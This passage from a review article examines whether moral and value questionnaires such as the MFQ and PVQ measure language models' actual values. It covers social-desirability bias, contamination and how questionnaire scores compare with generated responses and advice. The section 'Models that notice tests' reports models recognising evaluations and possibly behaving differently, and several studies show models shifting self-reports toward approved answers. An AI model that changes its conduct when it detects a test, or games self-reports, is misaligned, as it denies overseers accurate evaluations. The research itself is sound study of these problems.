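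Even a text written to express a particular value may not express it. When *Value Portrait* (2025) had GPT-4o write responses for specific values, only 11.25% matched the intended value. The project dropped this approach and asked people how similar each response was to themselves, then linked responses to values by correlating these ratings with the same people's questionnaire scores. This replaces the coder's judgment with a statistical pattern, but it also makes the questionnaire the standard for the free text, so the two are no longer independent.

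### Value charts from a survey and from chats

With people, researchers can compare the two methods and then ask the respondents which result fits them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions didn't mention values, and the conversations were about work, friends, hobbies and whatever else came up. Participants also filled in a 57-item version of the PVQ, which measures 19 values with three items each. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same items on that person's behalf.

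The participants saw both results as charts without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the survey chart represented their values better, and five chose the one from the chats. One of the five had misread some survey questions. Another, who is Korean, thought that Koreans tend to pick middle answers and that the model's stronger ratings were more accurate.

The result favors the survey but does not independently test which chart is true. People were comparing their own answers with someone else's guess, and the same self-image probably influenced both their survey answers and their choice of chart. Yun and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish perceived from actual alignment. If a researcher showed a language model two moral profiles and asked which fit better, its reply would also be a self-report.

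The scores from the two sources agreed moderately. They matched exactly in 30.1% of cases and were within one point in 63.6%, compared with 17% and 44% for random picks on a six-point scale. The model's answers were slightly more internally consistent than the participants' own, with a median reliability of 0.78 compared with 0.72. This could mean that the model detected stable values, or that it applied one general impression of each person to all three items for a value.

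Yet the chats and the survey were almost equally useful for imitating people. A model answered questions in each participant's place, for example about the responsibilities of the wealthy, using either the chats or just the 19 survey scores. Participants rated the answers from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on the chats averaged 77%, those based on the survey 73%, and those based on random values 51%. Participants' comments suggest that the chats mainly added personal details and tone, which can make an answer sound right without reflecting the person's values more accurately.

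Interviews can also make people look more consistent than they are. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether a model could predict people's decisions from interviews with them, using pairs of questions meant to bring out the same stance. The predictions were more consistent within pairs than the people's actual answers. Even with the full interview, the predictions were right about whether a given person would be consistent only 51.3% of the time, about chance.

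In the chat study, the model sometimes underestimated how much participants cared about topics they had not discussed. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6. The model gave it a 2, explaining that he did not think about this, although the subject had never come up. The participant then began to doubt his own answer. Another participant rated caring for nature at 6, and the model again gave it a 2.

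An interviewer can prevent this kind of error by asking about every foundation. But after a question about purity, for example, the interviewer can no longer tell whether the model would have considered it without being asked. Neuman and colleagues dealt with this by asking their open questions first, which at least separates the concerns a model raises by itself from the ones it discusses when asked.

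## Why models recognise questionnaire items and give socially approved answers

A questionnaire item often reveals what the researcher wants to measure. The MFQ statement that all children need to learn respect for authority names the foundation it measures, which is authority. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, one portrait for power describes someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things. A model that can tell what an item measures can often also tell which answer people would approve of, and developers train models to give such answers.

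This can produce a coherent profile even if the model has no tendency to favor the same values in other tasks, such as giving advice. For example, a short program could return 6 for any portrait containing "help" or "equal" and 1 for any containing "rich" or "in charge". Its benevolence answers would agree with one another, as would its power answers, and its scores would be the same on every run and in any item order. Yet the program would have no concern for anybody and couldn't give advice.

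A model that reliably put other people's welfare first might give the same answers as the program, so researchers can't tell the two apart from the profile alone. They have therefore tested whether the answers change when they make the test's purpose more or less obvious, and whether the same profile appears in responses to ordinary requests.

### Social desirability in people and models

Psychologists have studied socially approved answers since the 1950s. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Edwards introduced the concept of social desirability in 1953 as the relationship between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to claim it. The Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960 measures the tendency to give socially approved answers, using statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Someone who claims many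 such virtues is probably trying to make a good impression.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a similar tendency in eight language models. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with answers from 1 to 5, and varied how many items each prompt contained. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

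| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved toward the end of the scale that people prefer, and all eight models showed this bias. When prompts contained ten items instead of one, Llama 3's scores shifted by an average of 0.98 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18.

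A longer list of items makes the purpose of the test easier to guess. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. But a longer list also allows the answers to influence one another. Salecha and colleagues therefore sent GPT-4 single items and told it they came from a Big Five survey. This shifted the scores about as much as asking five items at once, so stating the purpose of the test seems to affect the answers even when the prompt contains no other items.

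A tendency to agree with items may explain some of the shift. When the researchers reworded every item so that agreeing with it indicated less of the trait, GPT-4's average shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Despite the bias, Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 on every subscale.

Salecha and colleagues expected similar results for other questionnaires as well known as the Big Five, but perhaps not for less familiar or less value-laden ones. The MFQ is well known and value-laden, but it's not always clear which answers people would approve of. Almost everyone approves of kindness and fairness, whereas approval of obedience, patriotism or chastity depends on the audience. A model that gave broadly acceptable answers would probably score high on care and fairness and lower on the other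 three foundations, a profile researchers would describe as liberal.

### Instructions to make a good impression

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can improve their scores on purpose. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people with known Big Five scores. They rated 60 personality statements twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers calculated

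d = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

where Δ is the change in one persona's score, with the sign reversed for neuroticism, and SD(Δ) is how much that change varies between personas. If three personas' agreeableness scores rise by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, d is 1.0/0.2, or 5. Rises of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 also give 5, so a large d may mean only that a small shift was very uniform.

Scores shifted significantly toward the socially approved end for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then presented the same statements in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair measured different traits but were about equally desirable, and the model had to choose which one described the persona better. In this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

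The pairs reproduced the personas' intended profiles less accurately than the ratings did, although most correlations were still 0.50 or above. They also produced 30 answers instead of 60. Scores based on fewer answers are noisier, which makes d smaller, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer answers rather than from the format.

The experiment shows that models can use rating scales to present themselves favorably when told to, but it doesn't show how much they do this without being told. A moral version would be harder to build because it would need to pair statements about, say, care and authority that people find equally desirable. Okada and colleagues used ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to match their statements, and warn that such judgments depend on culture. Liberals and conservatives would probably disagree about many of the pairs.

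### Published items and scoring keys

Models may also know the questionnaires from their training data. The MFQ, the PVQ and their scoring keys are available online, and many papers reprint them. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data "contamination". *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests 21 models for contamination from four questionnaires, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44).

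The models had to reproduce an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The researchers measured how similar in meaning the result was to the original, where 1 means identical. For comparison, they calculated how similar each item was to a general description of its construct. The models also had to fill in a missing keyword, match items to constructs and choose the answer that would give a specified score. These are the averages for three of the questionnaires:

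| Test | BFI-44 | PVQ-40 | MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the reproduced item to the original | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the construct's description to the original | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Correct keywords | 34% | 57% | 35% |
| Matching items to constructs (F1) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Average error when aiming for a score, in points | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread, but some of their tests support this more strongly than others. On the MFQ, the items that models reproduced were less similar to the originals than a general description of the foundation was. This gives little evidence that the models had memorised the wording, although a model might have memorised an item but not its number. GPT-5 did much better than most models, with an average similarity of 0.56 across the four questionnaires and 79% of the keywords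 correct.

A model could score highly at matching items to constructs without having memorised the questionnaire, because the wording of a statement about respect for authority is enough to link it to the authority foundation. It could also work out which answers give a high score from the statement and the answer scale. On the MFQ, models missed the target score by 0.68 points, whereas random answers would miss it by 2.17 on average. These results show that models can identify what the items measure and choose answers that produce a particular score, whether or not they have memorised the questionnaire.

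If models had only memorized the questionnaire items, researchers could solve the problem by writing new ones. But a model could still recognize the construct if the new items were just as obvious. Salecha and colleagues, for example, found about as much bias with paraphrased items as with the originals.

### A profile based on responses to real requests

Song, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model's questionnaire profile reappears when it responds to ordinary users, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They studied eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered the 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ and the 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory. The researchers presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results.

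The comparison uses the *Value Portrait* data, which contain 104 real queries. Some come from people's conversations with chatbots, and others from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each query has five responses written by GPT-4o. 681 people gave similarity ratings for the responses, with about 46 people rating each one. A response is linked to a value or personality trait only if its ratings have a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' own questionnaire scores.

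Song and colleagues calculated how probable each of the 520 prewritten responses was for each of the eight models, rather than having the models write their own. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable response.

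The score for a construct c is

score(c) = (1/|S_c|) × Σₛ [(1/|R_c,s|) × Σᵣ log P(r | s)]

Here S_c is the set of scenarios with at least one response linked to c, R_c,s is the set of linked responses in scenario s, and P(r | s) is the probability of response r in that scenario. The score averages over the linked responses within each scenario, then over the scenarios. Ranking all the constructs by this score gives the generation-probability profile, or generation profile for short.

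In an invented example with two scenarios, the first has two responses linked to benevolence, with log-probabilities of −140 and −160, which average −150. The second has one such response, at −170. The benevolence score is the average of −150 and −170, which is −160. Power has one linked response in each scenario, at −155 and −175, so its score is −165 and it ranks below benevolence.

This ranking can depend on response length, because every additional token lowers a response's log-probability. Suppose each benevolence response has 100 tokens and each power response has 110. Dividing by length changes the scores to −1.60 and −1.50 per token, so power now ranks first. The formula also doesn't subtract each scenario's average, so a construct can rank high because its responses belong to scenarios in which all five responses are probable.

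To check whether the prewritten responses were realistic, the researchers sampled ten responses to each query from each model and ranked them together with the five prewritten ones. The most probable prewritten response had a median rank of 4 out of 15, but its median rank was 11 for both Gemma models, so the prewritten responses, which came from GPT-4o, fit those models less naturally.

### Agreement between the profiles

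Song and colleagues compared the profiles by Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a construct's two ranks and n is the number of constructs. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five traits, exchanging the first and last is enough to lower it from 1 to −0.6, so the personality results for individual models are unstable. The averages for the eight models are more informative:

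| Profiles compared | Using whole responses | Using the average per token |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | – |
| PVQ-40 and generation | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| PVQ-21 and generation | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | 0.77 | – |
| BFI-44 and generation | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| BFI-10 and generation | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The two questionnaires of each pair agreed much better with each other than with the generation profile, and the difference was statistically significant for both values and personality under either scoring method. Part of the agreement between questionnaires probably comes from their similar wording, so 0.74 is a demanding standard for a completely different method. But the choice between scoring whole responses and averaging per token changed the generation profile's correlation with the PVQ-40 from 0.31 to about zero, so the generation profile also depends on the method used.

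The results also varied between models. For values, the correlation between the PVQ-40 and the generation profile was 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. A single correction therefore couldn't convert every model's questionnaire scores into generation scores.

Power ranked higher in the generation profile than on the PVQ-40 for all eight models, as one would expect if models understate a value that people disapprove of. Hedonism ranked lower for all eight, so social desirability alone doesn't account for both results. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite pattern for hedonism, with models avoiding claiming it when asked directly but showing it in indirect prompts.

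### Consistency within a construct

A model with a stable concern for others should give similar answers to items about that concern. Song and colleagues measured this with eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in item scores explained by the construct each item belongs to. Suppose a model answers two benevolence items with 6 and 5 and two power items with 1 and 2. The construct explains 16/17 of the variation, so η² is 0.94. If the model instead answers the benevolence items with 6 and 1 and the power items with 5 and 2, both constructs average 3.5, so η² is 0.

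Even random grouping produces some η² by chance, so shuffled construct labels serve as a baseline. Average η² was 0.526 on the PVQ-40, compared with 0.231 for shuffled labels, and 0.492 on the BFI-44, compared with 0.093. In the generation profiles, the average for values was 0.038, about the same as the 0.040 for shuffled labels, and the result for personality was no better. A model that gave similar answers to all the benevolence portraits did not consistently assign higher probabilities to the responses linked to benevolence.

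This could mean that models answer questionnaires consistently because they recognise the items. But the log-probabilities also depend on length, vocabulary and scenario, and this variation could hide a weak preference for a value. Human ratings of the same responses help separate these explanations.

### What the human data show

Song and colleagues used 24,320 ratings from 559 *Value Portrait* participants, who had also filled in the PVQ-21 values questionnaire and the BFI-10 personality questionnaire. They used four fifths of the participants to determine which responses were linked to which values and traits, then tested those links on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. People gave higher ratings to the responses that matched their own questionnaire profile, for both values and personality.

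People's questionnaire scores are related to how they rate responses. The relationship is statistically clear but very small, with partial correlations of 0.06 for values and 0.03 for personality. A person's value score would be little help in predicting how they rate a single response.

Human ratings also showed more consistency within values than the models' probabilities did. With the same links, η² was 0.084 for people and 0.022 for the models, while a random grouping would give 0.023. The value data can therefore show consistency if it exists. It is unclear whether the personality data can, because the corresponding human result was not significant. People rated texts they were shown, while the models' scores are probabilities of producing those texts. Song and colleagues do not treat the size of the gap as a measure of how models differ from people.

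### Obvious items and rewritten ones

To test how obvious the constructs are, Song and colleagues showed the models each item with the definition of a construct and asked whether the item measured it. They left out one model that often gave no answer. The average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires, but 0.09 for the *Value Portrait* items. Similarly, a program that compares the meanings of sentences chose the right construct for 77% to 81% of questionnaire items, compared with 11% to 26% of the prewritten responses.

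For agreeableness, a BFI item describes someone with "a forgiving nature", while one of the real queries is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Recognition may also be low because the links come from correlations in people's ratings, so some responses may be poor indicators of the value they are linked to. The human results make this less likely for values as a whole, but don't rule it out for individual responses.

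A more direct test was to rewrite the questionnaires. The researchers replaced all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 with less obvious versions that were meant to measure the same constructs. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The eight models then answered the new items:

| Measure | PVQ-40 original | PVQ-40 rewritten | BFI-44 original | BFI-44 rewritten |
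|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the construct (F1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Consistency within constructs (η²) | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.241 |
| Correlation with the generation profile | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The evidence is clearer for personality than for values. Consistency on the BFI-44 fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). On the PVQ-40, it fell in five of the eight, and the average change was not significant (p = 0.078). The models still recognized most of the rewritten value items, so the experiment may have been too weak a test for values.

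More specific items might also make people less consistent, since someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation. Human answers to the new items would be needed to tell how much of the drop is specific to language models. But the higher correlations with the generation profile suggest that the rewriting removed part of the reason the two methods gave different results.

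### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is a plausible cause of socially desirable answers, since it rewards helpful and considerate responses. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models often fail to answer in the requested format, so they used the probabilities that both versions assigned to the numbered options.

After tuning, questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. In the generation profiles, the same constructs rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Tuning therefore made the models describe themselves as kinder without consistently making responses that express these traits more probable relative to the others.

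It had changed the generation profiles in other ways. These changes across all ten values were similar in the four pairs of models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of changes have the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The generation changes and the PVQ-40 changes in the same pair had a cosine similarity of only −0.10.

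Tuning also made answers to the original PVQ-40 more consistent within each value, raising η² from 0.417 to 0.613. On the rewritten items, η² barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.447. One would expect this if training strengthens the link between a recognizable value and its approved answer. However, with only four pairs of models, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.0625, and the BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern.

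### Personas change the questionnaire more than the responses

A persona prompt can make the value of a questionnaire seem greater than it is. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as someone from one of eight groups and measured how the profile changed. They compared these changes with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey:

| Persona | Similarity to human differences, PVQ-40 | Similarity to human differences, generation profile |
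|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the PVQ-40, the models mostly reproduced the direction of the human differences, although they did poorly for women and graduates. They also exaggerated the differences, with an average change of 0.67 relative to the spread of values in the original profile, compared with 0.20 in the human data. This exaggeration resembles the caricature of a conservative that Abdulhai and colleagues found in GPT-3.

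The generation profiles also changed, by 0.37 on the same measure, but the changes did not follow the human pattern. Opposite personas tended to produce results with opposite signs, such as −0.69 for right-wing and 0.65 for left-wing. This would happen if both prompts moved the model's probabilities in roughly the same direction, because the two human groups differ from the average in opposite directions. A company that used the PVQ to check whether a chatbot was playing an elderly conservative could get a convincing profile even if the chatbot's preferences between responses showed no such pattern.

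### How far the results apply to moral profiles

Song and colleagues' experiment covers values and personality but not moral foundations. The MFQ shares some of the relevant features. Its items are easy to match to foundations, as Han and colleagues found, and many describe something most people plainly approve or disapprove of. Recognition probably affects MFQ scores, but a correlation of 0.31 for a different questionnaire can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

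Scoring prewritten responses also doesn't show what a model would write freely. A model may assign a low probability to all five texts and write something else, perhaps with a clearer preference for one value. Because GPT-4o wrote all the texts, their probabilities partly reflect how similar a model's style is to GPT-4o's. An advantage of the method is that no coder has to decide which value a new response expresses. Its scores lie somewhere between a self-report and actual behavior, and Song and colleagues recommend adding an analysis of free responses. They recommend using the generation profile to supplement questionnaires, which is more cautious than replacing them.

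The method needs the probability that a model assigns to every token in a given text. Outside researchers can't get these probabilities for many commercial models, but the companies that build the models have them and could run the test themselves.

### Models that notice tests

Recent models recognize many kinds of test, including ones designed to look like real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic later withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model had shown clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios as tests and that the company did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations.

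Developers describe the same problem in their 2026 system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being evaluated, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic adds that Claude Mythos 5 does not always express such awareness in its writing, so counting its remarks underestimates how often it is aware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to interpret its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

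These reports mostly concern safety tests, and a model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects from this on Sonnet 5's behaviour. But a moral questionnaire is much easier to recognise than a simulated work task, since few users ask a chatbot to rate 30 statements from 0 to 5. The model also only has to describe itself, without taking any action that could contradict the description.

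Anthropic's interviews with Claude Mythos 5.1 show how hard it is to interpret a model's self-descriptions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model rated its circumstances as mildly positive, with high consistency across repeated interviews. The concern it raised most often was that it might answer positively only because of its training. That concern may itself be a product of training, so it doesn't establish whether the ratings are accurate.

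## Whether questionnaire scores predict judgements of cases, advice and actions

A model can give justice the highest rating on the MFQ without having to trade it off against anything else. The rating is useful only if it helps predict the model's other output, such as its verdict on a case of cheating or its advice to a user considering cheating. Several research teams have tested this by giving the same models a questionnaire and a more practical task.

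### Fairness in four kinds of task

A researcher can ask a model to endorse a principle, judge a case, advise a user or act. For fairness, the tasks might look like this:

| Task | Example | What the researcher records | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse a principle | The MFQ statement that justice is a society's most important requirement | Agreement, from 0 to 5 | A habit of agreeing, or recognition of what the item measures |
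| Judge a case | A vignette in which a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam | Wrongness, from 1 to 5 | How severe the model's ratings are in general |
| Advise a user | Whether a company should release an upgrade that makes its older products obsolete | Whether the advice favors the fair option | The company's other interests and the user's wishes |
| Act | An AI agent with access to the payroll divides a bonus budget among the staff (an invented case) | The payments | The employer's instructions and the agent's mistakes |

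A model's questionnaire answers and its advice can differ for good reasons. A model could endorse justice on a questionnaire and still advise a company to release an upgrade, because the new version works better and customers can keep the old one. This advice is a poor test of the questionnaire because it depends on much more than justice.

Asking a model how it would divide bonuses is different from letting it make the payments. The answer is still a self-report, even though it describes an action. Most of the available studies measure only judgments, advice or stated choices.

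### From principles to cases

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, compared models' answers about moral principles with their judgements of specific cases. They gave the MFQ and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to four leading models of the time. Llama 2's answers exceeded its length limit and Gemini Pro almost never returned a complete set of ratings, so the comparison covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

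Each model answered both questionnaires in one conversation, 100 times with the MFQ first and 100 times with the vignettes first. This left 189 usable runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude, and the researchers treated each run as a separate respondent. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha for each foundation and compared the averages with those of people in earlier studies:

| Respondents | MFQ | Vignettes |
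|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Apart from Claude's answers to the MFQ, the models were roughly as consistent within each questionnaire as people were.

To see whether the MFQ predicted the vignette ratings, the researchers fitted a regression for each type of vignette:

V = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × fairness + b₃ × loyalty + b₄ × authority + b₅ × purity + error

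V is the average wrongness rating in one run, and the five predictors are the MFQ scores from the same run. The result of interest is R², the share of the variation in V that the MFQ scores explain:

| Vignettes | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Care (emotional harm) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Care (physical harm) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Authority | 0.04 | 0.05 |
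| Purity | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Liberty | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In the human study that Nunes and colleagues used as a baseline, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.38. The square roots of R² give correlations of 0.41 to 0.62 for people and 0.09 to 0.32 for the models. With this many runs, five columns of random numbers would produce an R² of about 0.03, so GPT-4's results are close to chance.

In people, the MFQ score for each moral foundation predicted ratings of the vignettes about that foundation. In the models, the fairness score had almost no relation to ratings of the fairness vignettes, with coefficients of −0.03 for Claude and −0.01 for GPT-4. Only GPT-4's loyalty score and Claude's purity score predicted ratings of the matching vignettes. But Claude's purity score also predicted harsher ratings on every other type of vignette, so it may have reflected a general tendency to rate harshly.

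Unreliable answers could weaken such a relationship. The standard formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(α₁ × α₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two questionnaires. For GPT-4, the square root is 0.76, so a perfect relationship would still have appeared as a correlation of 0.76. Inconsistency within the questionnaires can't explain why GPT-4's correlations were so much lower.

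*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* later summarized this experiment as finding reasonable validity but low reliability. Nunes and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, with reasonable consistency within each questionnaire but almost no connection between the two questionnaires.

### Whether "hypocrisy" is the right word

Nunes and colleagues define hypocrisy as endorsing a value in the abstract and contradicting it in a concrete case. Their example is someone who rates fairness as highly relevant and then says that copying in an exam is not at all wrong. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about the definition and that some think hypocrisy requires deception. They argue that a language model can be judged only by its text, so declaring a value and then contradicting it is enough to count as pretence.

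But their regressions don't test for that contradiction. Suppose a model's fairness score is between 4.4 and 4.6 in every run, and it rates the wrongness of cheating between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5. If the small differences between runs are random, R² will be about zero, even though the model strongly endorsed fairness and condemned cheating every time. R² would also be about zero for a model that fits the definition of a hypocrite because it always endorses fairness and always excuses cheating.

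The human baseline has a different meaning because it comes from differences between people. People who care more about loyalty tend to judge betrayal more harshly, but repeated runs of one model may not differ in their values at all. In the 99 runs where Claude answered the MFQ first, its answers to the 30 items never changed from run to run, so its MFQ scores couldn't predict any other differences between those runs.

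The word also fits the vignettes poorly, because hypocrites are usually lenient toward themselves and strict with others, and the vignettes only ask about other people's behavior. Someone who values fairness highly but considers copying in an exam a minor offense may just be forgiving. "Incoherence" would be a more accurate word for a conflict between the two sets of answers. To demonstrate it, a researcher would have to compare how strongly a model endorses a value with how strongly it condemns violations of that value.

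Still, the experiment shows that small changes in a model's MFQ scores from one run to the next predict very little about its vignette ratings, even in the same conversation. Finding out whether the MFQ can rank different models would require testing many of them.

### Three questionnaires and 17 models

Researchers at the University of Mannheim took this approach in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They tested two versions of Gemini 2.5 and 15 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered the MFQ, a questionnaire on sexism and another on racism. Each model received the items one at a time, with an instruction to pick an option, and completed the whole procedure five times.

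The team measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change to the prompt. They rephrased the items, listed the answer options in reverse, or replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. One rephrased item, for example, calls sexual purity "an essential and precious virtue" where the original praises chastity. These are the results for the MFQ:

| Change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
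|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased items | 0.63 | 0.41 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.85 (Centaur) |
| Reversed options | 0.58 | 0.40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.72 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Question mark for colon | 0.88 | 0.61 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.97 (three models) |

Rephrasing can slightly change the meaning of an item, so the researchers also gave both versions to 150 people in the United States and analyzed answers from the 144 who passed the attention checks. Most models were about as consistent as people, and the few exceptions were on the racism questionnaire. The standard was lenient, because a model failed only if it would have been a statistical outlier among the people. For example, if the middle half of the people had kept between 55% and 75% of their answers, a model that kept only 25% could have passed. People may also have remembered their earlier answers, since they completed both versions in one session.

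Reversing the order of the options changed about four in ten answers to the MFQ, though order should make no difference. On the racism questionnaire, changing the punctuation altered none of Gemma 3 1B's answers, while changing the order of the options altered all of them. This would happen if the model picked options by their position in the list.

Some of the changes are random, since the team ran each model at its default temperature. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 33% of its MFQ answers when only the punctuation differed and 38% when the options were reversed, so the order itself may have had little effect. The measure also counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 0 to 5. A model can therefore have low consistency and still get a similar profile each time.

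The Mannheim team concluded that reliability was moderate, then checked convergent validity using three relationships known from research on people. Across the 17 models, sexism correlated with racism at 0.53, authority with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness with hostile sexism at −0.28. All three correlations were in the expected direction. But with only 17 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so only the first provides much support. The correlation between sexism and racism could also result from a general tendency to reject offensive statements.

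### MFQ scores and advice on dilemmas

The researchers compared questionnaire scores with the advice models gave on 227 everyday dilemmas, taken from an existing dataset and Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma concerned one moral foundation and came with a possible action that either supported or violated that foundation. The models wrote their advice as free text, and GPT-4o classified whether it favored the action. A model's score for a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported that foundation.

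Centaur followed the instructions too poorly to be included. The other 16 models scored as follows:

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average advice score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.56 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.65 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.37 | 0.32–0.46 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.28 | 0.23–0.34 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.51 | 0.39–0.57 |

For each of the five foundations, the team ranked the models by MFQ score and by advice score, then correlated the two rankings. Every correlation was negative or weakly positive, so a model with a higher fairness score, for example, was not reliably more likely to recommend the fair option. The researchers conclude that MFQ scores do not reflect how the models behave.

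The advice data alone can't support a conclusion that strong. The models gave similar advice, so any ranking of them is unreliable. On fairness, 12 of the 16 scored between 0.61 and 0.69, a difference of about three dilemmas out of 43. With 16 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 would also be compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. The experiment gives no sign that the MFQ predicts advice, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship.

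Some of the labels are also debatable. In one care dilemma, a pet dog has bitten and seriously injured a neighbor's child, and only putting the dog down counts as caring. A model that recommended keeping the dog alive would lose points for care, even if it cited concern for the animal. In a loyalty dilemma about whether to report an underperforming colleague, reporting counts as loyal, presumably to the team, although many people would call it disloyal.

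The grader introduces further noise. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in 88% of 100 answers, and most of the mismatches involved ambiguous advice. If the errors were random reversals, a model that truly supported a foundation in a share p of its advice would get an average score of

0.88p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.12 + 0.76p

and real differences between models would shrink by about a quarter. Ambiguous advice also doesn't count in favor of any foundation, so a model that often hedges gets lower scores on all five.

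The correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show whether the MFQ describes a single model's priorities. Averaged over the models, advice favored fairness and care more often than loyalty and authority, and many MFQ profiles show the same pattern. But the dilemmas differ between foundations, and a set in which authority was easier to favor could have reversed the order. A better test would use dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, so that each piece of advice shows which one the model prioritized.

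### Reference letters and housing

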